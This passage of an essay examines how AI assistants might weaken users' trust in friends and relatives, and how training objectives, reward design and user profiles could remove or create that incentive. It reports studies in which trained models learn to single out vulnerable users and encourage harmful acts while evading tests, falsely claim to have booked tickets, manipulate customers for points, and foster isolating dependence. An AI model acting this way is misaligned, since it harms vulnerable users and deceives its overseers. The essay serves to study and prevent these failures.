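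The strongest reply is that a company that earns money from subscriptions or attention may gain when users prefer its product to their friends, so it isn't neutral about that choice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising for users' benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time spent in its products. A root-level rule makes that promise easier to check. If users could switch the rule off, the developer of a companion app could get them to do it with a button on the first screen marked "deeper connection", and earn more from everyone who pressed it.

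But a company facing lawsuits over isolated users also has reason to have its chatbot mention friends and therapists at every opportunity, whether or not it helps. Fear of lawsuits seems to have made the Sichuan chatbot too cautious about medicines in a similar way.

These replies justify OpenAI's ban on undermining human relationships better than the other part of its rule, which has the assistant encourage users to see people. The ban restricts what a company may do to its users, and an adult who enjoys talking to an AI loses little by it. They can still chat all evening with an assistant that never claims to understand them better than their sister does. Suggestions to see people are meant to influence the user's own choices, so an adult who asks the assistant to stop making them should usually get their way, unless there are signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or a partner who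 has cut them off from everyone else.

OpenAI's examples are compatible with this. The good reply to the lonely user offers to talk and doesn't mention anyone else. The good reply to the user with romantic feelings accepts those feelings as long as the rest of the user's life doesn't suffer. The assistant could treat the widower who has outlived his friends the same way. It might mention the local choir once and, if he says he has never liked singing, talk to him about something else.

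## Modelling a user's trust without an incentive to change it

A company can forbid its assistant to isolate users and still unintentionally reward it for doing so during training. Companies train assistants partly by reinforcement learning, in which software gives the assistant's replies a score, called a reward, and adjusts the assistant to produce more of the kind that score well. If the reward depends partly on how often users come back, replies that leave a user with fewer people to talk to may score well.

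Several groups have developed methods for removing such incentives, mostly for content recommendation. Nobody seems to have tried the methods on users' trust in other people.

### Two duties as formulas

Let T be a user's estimate of how reliable a person is in some matter, and W how reliable that person really is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If a user thinks there is a 40% chance that her sister would keep a secret, and the real chance is 80%, then T is 0.4 and W is 0.8. T is the part of trust that can be accurate or inaccurate. It isn't the whole of trust, since the user might think her sister reliable and still be unwilling to confide in her.

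An assistant that actively supports warranted trust would choose replies that make this quantity as small as possible:

(T − W)²

Trusting too much is as bad as trusting too little, so the assistant should sometimes lower a user's trust. This fits O'Neill's view that the aim is well-placed trust rather than more trust.

Non-interference requires only that a reply not earn a higher reward because it changed T. W doesn't appear in this rule, so a company can follow it without knowing anything about the sister.

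The formal rule is also narrower than the duty not to weaken warranted trust. An assistant that gains nothing from a user's doubts about her sister could still cause them by giving careless advice. And the rule allows an honest reply that happens to lower the user's trust in her sister.

Avoiding W is a big advantage because W is hard to estimate. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) gave five models descriptions of invented people and asked, for example, how much to lend a business owner or how long to leave children with a babysitter. The models distinguished descriptions of competent, kind or honest people from their opposites, but the descriptions affected the models' answers much more than they affected human participants' answers. Describing a manager as competent instead of incompetent raised the models' ratings by 3.58 points on average,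 and people's by 1.57. Some models also consistently favoured older and male loan applicants.

Because the people were invented, the experiment can't show whether anyone's judgement was accurate. It suggests that an assistant's estimate of W would tend to be extreme and might depend on the sister's age or religion. An assistant would also usually have only one person's account.

### Rewards that arrive through trust

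In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. They suggest political beliefs as an example. A user's trust in their sister also seems delicate, since few people would want a company to decide how much they should trust her.

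Their method uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from a decision to the things it affects and finally to the reward. For an assistant rewarded partly for return visits, the diagram would contain two routes:

reply → helpfulness → reward

reply → trust in the sister → later sessions → reward

Training can create an incentive to control something only if the assistant's decision affects its reward through that thing. The second route from decision to reward passes through the user's trust, so the assistant could learn to influence that trust to earn reward.

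Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrow from the reply to trust when they calculate the reward. The software calculates what her trust would have been after some default reply, then scores the actual reply as if her trust had that value. Turning her against her sister might still bring her back more often, but this would not increase the assistant's reward.

Someone has to choose the default, and the most principled choice is to simulate how the user's trust would develop if a system known to be safe were answering her. Cruder options are to assume that her trust follows its usual course or stays at its current value.

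One example of the method is software that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. Ordinary training produces software that pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the new objective, the software takes the long path, because the reward is calculated as though the person were still in the way. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path.

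An assistant trained like this could similarly adapt when a user falls out with her sister, perhaps by suggesting someone else to call, but it would have no incentive to cause the quarrel. It would also have no particular incentive to help end it, just as the objective doesn't reward pulling the person out of the river.

### A worked example

Suppose a user has had a terrible week and asks an assistant what to do. The company's raters score each reply for helpfulness, and the reward is that score plus 0.1 for every later session that month. All the numbers here are invented.

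| | Helpfulness | Later sessions | Ordinary reward | Reward with sessions fixed at four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A suggests asking her sister for help | 1.0 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reply B hints that her sister won't understand | 0.9 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Ordinary training favours reply B, although the raters thought it was worse than A. If the company counts the same number of later sessions for both replies, whether four or any other number, training favours A.

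The example is simpler than the real method, which would ignore only the sessions that result from a change in trust. If she came back once more because A was good advice, that session should count. Telling the two kinds of session apart is hard. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify such effects over more than one step, so a company would need a realistic simulation of its users or strong assumptions.

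Leaving later sessions out of the reward would be much easier, but the incentive can return if developers select among versions of a system. Farquhar's team used a simulation of content recommendation that periodically replaced the worst-performing recommenders with copies of the best. A company that tests several versions of its assistant and keeps the one with the most return visits does something similar, whatever reward it used in training.

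Holding later sessions fixed also fails if the helpfulness score is wrong. Suppose the raters enjoy B's sympathy and give it 1.1. B then scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4, even with later sessions fixed. This could easily happen, since Claude users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a potential for distortion. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues more broadly that training on immediate satisfaction neglects long-term effects, including effects on relationships. The company would need raters who ask whether B had any grounds for its hint.

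Active support can fail in a more dangerous way. Suppose the sister is exploiting the user, so that W is really 0.2, but the assistant has set it at 0.9. Reply A would raise the user's trust to 0.8, and B would lower it to 0.3. If the company drops later sessions and subtracts (T − W)² from helpfulness, the scores are:

| | Assistant's estimate, W = 0.9 | True value, W = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1.0 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 1.0 − 0.36 = 0.64 |
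| Reply B | 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54 | 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89 |

With the wrong estimate, the assistant sends her back to the person exploiting her, and the objective makes it prefer that reply more strongly than helpfulness alone would. The error would cause the same harm in every later conversation until someone corrected it.

Non-interference doesn't automatically protect her, because reply A also wins when sessions are fixed. Suppose a third reply points out that her sister has borrowed money three times and never repaid it, and the raters give it 1.2. It beats the other two, even though it lowers her trust in her sister. Non-interference allows this because the reply's score comes from its helpfulness, and none of it comes from her having one fewer person to turn to.

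### Harm without an incentive

Removing an incentive protects people only if the assistant's ordinary behaviour is unlikely to harm them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, and their simulation of content recommendation did not meet it. Their method slowed the drift in users' tastes without making recommendations meaningfully less accurate. But the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

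Political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear arguments from many directions. A user's trust in their sister has less of this protection because hardly anyone else discusses her with them, and an assistant might be the only one that does so every night. In the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, participants also became less satisfied with their social lives, although the researchers had not trained the chatbot to keep them coming back.

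*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a model can drift from its usual character as an assistant during long emotional conversations. In one example, a user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience and later decided never to talk to anyone else again. The model, Qwen 3 32B, promised "I will be with you forever" and missed a possible reference to suicide. The paper attributes this response to the drift, so taking return visits out of the reward would probably not have prevented it.

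### Penalising changes in what people want

A company could instead penalise its system for changing people, whether or not the system gains from it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way to do this for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can infer users' preferences and predict how a new recommender would change them. They then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", meaning changes they have some reason to trust.

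They used two such comparisons. One assumes preferences stay as they were at the start. The other uses the preferences people would develop if they saw random content, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The new objective adds up how engaging the chosen items are under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with random content. A recommender that makes people like something and then supplies it does well on only the first of these three measures.

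In a simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards the preferences that made them most predictable. With the new objective, engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the sum of the three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The recommender was trained on that sum, so the rise is unsurprising. More usefully, the method still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of the simulated users. But a company that sells advertising would probably be reluctant to lose 30% of its engagement, and real people are more complicated than the simulated ones.

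For trust, the obvious comparison is with people who have no assistant, and a randomised trial could estimate how their trust changes. A serious drawback of the penalty is that, unlike a path-specific objective, it would count against an assistant that helped a woman discover her partner's deceit.

### Which version of the user should judge?

Two years later, Carroll, Foote and other colleagues (2024) concluded in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the problem may have no neat solution. In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100. If the system maximises the sum of his ratings, each made at the time, three showings give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone gives 0. The best strategy over three or more steps is therefore to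 convert him.

A user's view of her sister could change in the same way. The user may dislike the first hint that her sister is selfish, then come to agree and welcome the next ten. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a system could have when people's judgements can change. Five are most relevant to trust.

| Whose judgement counts | Problem when applied to the sister |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards winning her over early |
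| The user's at the start | May hold her to a view she now has good reason to drop |
| The one she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving her view, and can still reward some influence |
| A single "correct" one | Somebody has to choose it, as with W |
| Every version of her, all of whom must prefer the result to having no system | May leave the system nothing it can do |

All eight either risked harmful influence or were too cautious to be practical. Ordinary training also risks harmful influence, because people who rate a conversation after it ends judge it using views that the conversation may have changed.

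This analysis weakens the case for any formula meant to determine by itself how much a user should trust someone. It weakens the case for non-interference less, because non-interference isn't meant to determine that. But a path-specific objective also needs a default, and choosing one partly decides whose judgement counts.

*MONA* (2025) trains a system on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval, and proves that the system then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. An assistant trained this way would gain nothing from extra sessions next week. But it would still gain from approval, so an overseer who liked hearing that relatives are selfish would bring back the problem of the wrong helpfulness score.

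*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a path-specific method inside a language model. The method also runs the model on a version of the prompt without the social pressure, then pushes the model's internal state on the original prompt towards its state on that version. The aim is for the model to change its answer in response to evidence but not insistence. Nobody has applied this to trust, but it could help when a user presses an assistant to agree that her sister is a narcissist. The hard part would be deciding which of her messages are pressure and which are evidence.

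*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of trying to avoid it. It calls for people's values to develop in ways those people would endorse on reflection, based on good information and with limits on how far manipulation can shift them. This approach is closer to active support, and someone has to judge when those conditions are met. The paper offers a framework rather than a tested method. It also cites evidence that asking people about their preferences changes those preferences, which supports Baier's worry about inspecting the roots of trust.

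### Who could use a map of someone's trust?

Methods like these need some model of users' trust, at least during training. A company could build one from simulated users or paid volunteers, without ever recording whom its real users trust. Keeping such records would be a separate, riskier decision.

The main danger of estimating users' trust is that a manipulator could use the estimates to choose whom to target. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users gave a thumbs up when a therapy chatbot encouraged them to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard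 tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Nobody had told the model to look for vulnerable people. Information that a user trusts only the assistant would make such people much easier to find. Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This is a good argument for giving an assistant less information about its users' relationships.

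Filtering out bad examples may not be enough. In another of their experiments, a booking assistant learned to claim falsely that it had booked a ticket. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. A company that filtered out criticism of relatives might likewise end up with an assistant that says, "That sounds like a lot to explain to her," and so discourages the user from talking to a relative without criticizing her.

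A business that builds on someone else's model can also create the incentive with a written instruction. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested customer assistants with such instructions. One promised 100 points for getting the customer to choose a particular option. The assistant was also told to consider what the customer "believes, wants and fears". In one manipulative reply, an assistant told someone with back pain that a second opinion would probably just delay relief. Models differ in how they respond to such instructions. In *CogManip* (2026), goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent changed DeepSeek-V3.2's manipulation strategies but had almost no effect on GPT-5.4.

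Companies already store some of the information needed to map whom a user trusts. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about regular users who donated their data. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. Users may not be able to see everything that is stored about them. In the basic condition of the *FORGETMENOT* audit (2026), the memories that ChatGPT, Claude and Replika displayed covered 25-40% of the personal attributes tested, and Gemini and Copilot displayed none. Asking the assistants about specific attributes revealed more.

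The people on the map have even less control over it. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both let their email provider analyse their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a lot about Carol, who never agreed to the analysis. A user's sister whom an assistant has scored 0.3 for keeping secrets is in Carol's position, except that the provider also holds a judgement of her character, which she can't correct because she doesn't know it exists.

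She might also find out about the record. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that people who share an account can come across each other's prompts and replies. If the sisters share a subscription, discovering the record could end the relationship it was meant to protect. The review found far more evidence about people who use an assistant together than about those who appear only in someone else's messages, so the risks to people like Carol may be larger than the literature suggests.

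### Profile, conversation or general rules

A company that wants its assistant to respect users' trust in others has three main options.

| Design | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stored profile | Noticing that a user has stopped mentioning friends over several months | Leaks, manipulation, and errors that last |
| Inference within one conversation | Asking what this friend did, and adapting the advice | Misses slow changes |
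| General rules, no profile | Never talking a user out of seeking help, whoever the helper is | Can't tell a good confidant from a dangerous one |

General rules cover much of what an assistant needs to do to avoid interfering with a user's trust in other people, especially if the company also doesn't reward the assistant for return visits. But the assistant needs to learn something about a particular friend before it recommends confiding in them.

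An assistant can usually model users' trust within a single conversation. If it asks a user who has kept her secrets before, she can name someone, and the assistant doesn't have to remember the name afterwards. A mistake about her sister, for example, would then affect only that conversation.

A ban on stored profiles wouldn't stop the model from forming impressions. Yeo and Churina (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, found that three small open models internally distinguish written reviews that people find trustworthy from those they don't, although nobody had trained the models to do so. The study didn't look at descriptions of friends, but an assistant could plausibly form an impression of the sister from how the user describes her, even without a stored profile. Carroll and colleagues warn that ignoring a system's influence on people doesn't remove it, so a company that stores no profiles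 would still have to test how its assistant affects users' relationships.

A stored profile is easiest to justify for a user who withdraws from other people so slowly that no single conversation shows it. She might well want an assistant to notice. The company could let her opt in, show her everything it records, and keep the record out of anything that affects the assistant's reward. Profiling every user seems hard to justify, since most would face the risks without needing the help.

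### Should a maths tutor behave like a companion?

The right amount of modelling may also depend on what the assistant is for. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that people judge conduct by the relationship it belongs to. They distinguish relationships by how far each involves care, exchange, hierarchy, and romance or sex. In their example, a user says they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This reply would seem badly wrong from a mental health app but more understandable from a maths tutor.

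By the same reasoning, a chatbot that offers emotional support has good reason to ask whom a user can rely on, as a counsellor would. A maths tutor has no reason to work out whether a pupil trusts his father. But if the pupil says he is lonely and depressed, the tutor should at least tell him how to reach a school counsellor. An assistant supplied by an employer should probably infer less than either, because a list of the colleagues an employee distrusts could reach the employee's manager.

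Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI "layered", because the company that provides the system also shapes them. A friend who knows whom someone trusts does not usually work for a business that would profit from that knowledge. So even when a chatbot plays a caring role, users have reason to let it know less than they would a person in that role.

Non-interference should not vary in this way, because no legitimate role requires an assistant to profit from a user's distrust of other people. Companion chatbots are the hardest case. People often accept some jealousy from a human partner, who has needs of their own and may reasonably ask for more evenings together. If a chatbot copied this norm, complaining about the user's friends would be a convincing part of its role. But the chatbot probably has no needs that go unmet when the user sees friends, and the company would benefit from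 the extra evenings.

General-purpose assistants change roles within a single conversation. Someone might ask for help with a spreadsheet of household bills, then mention that her husband won't let her see the bank account. The assistant had no reason to ask about her marriage while it was fixing the formulas, but now it has one, and it could begin by asking whether anyone else knows.
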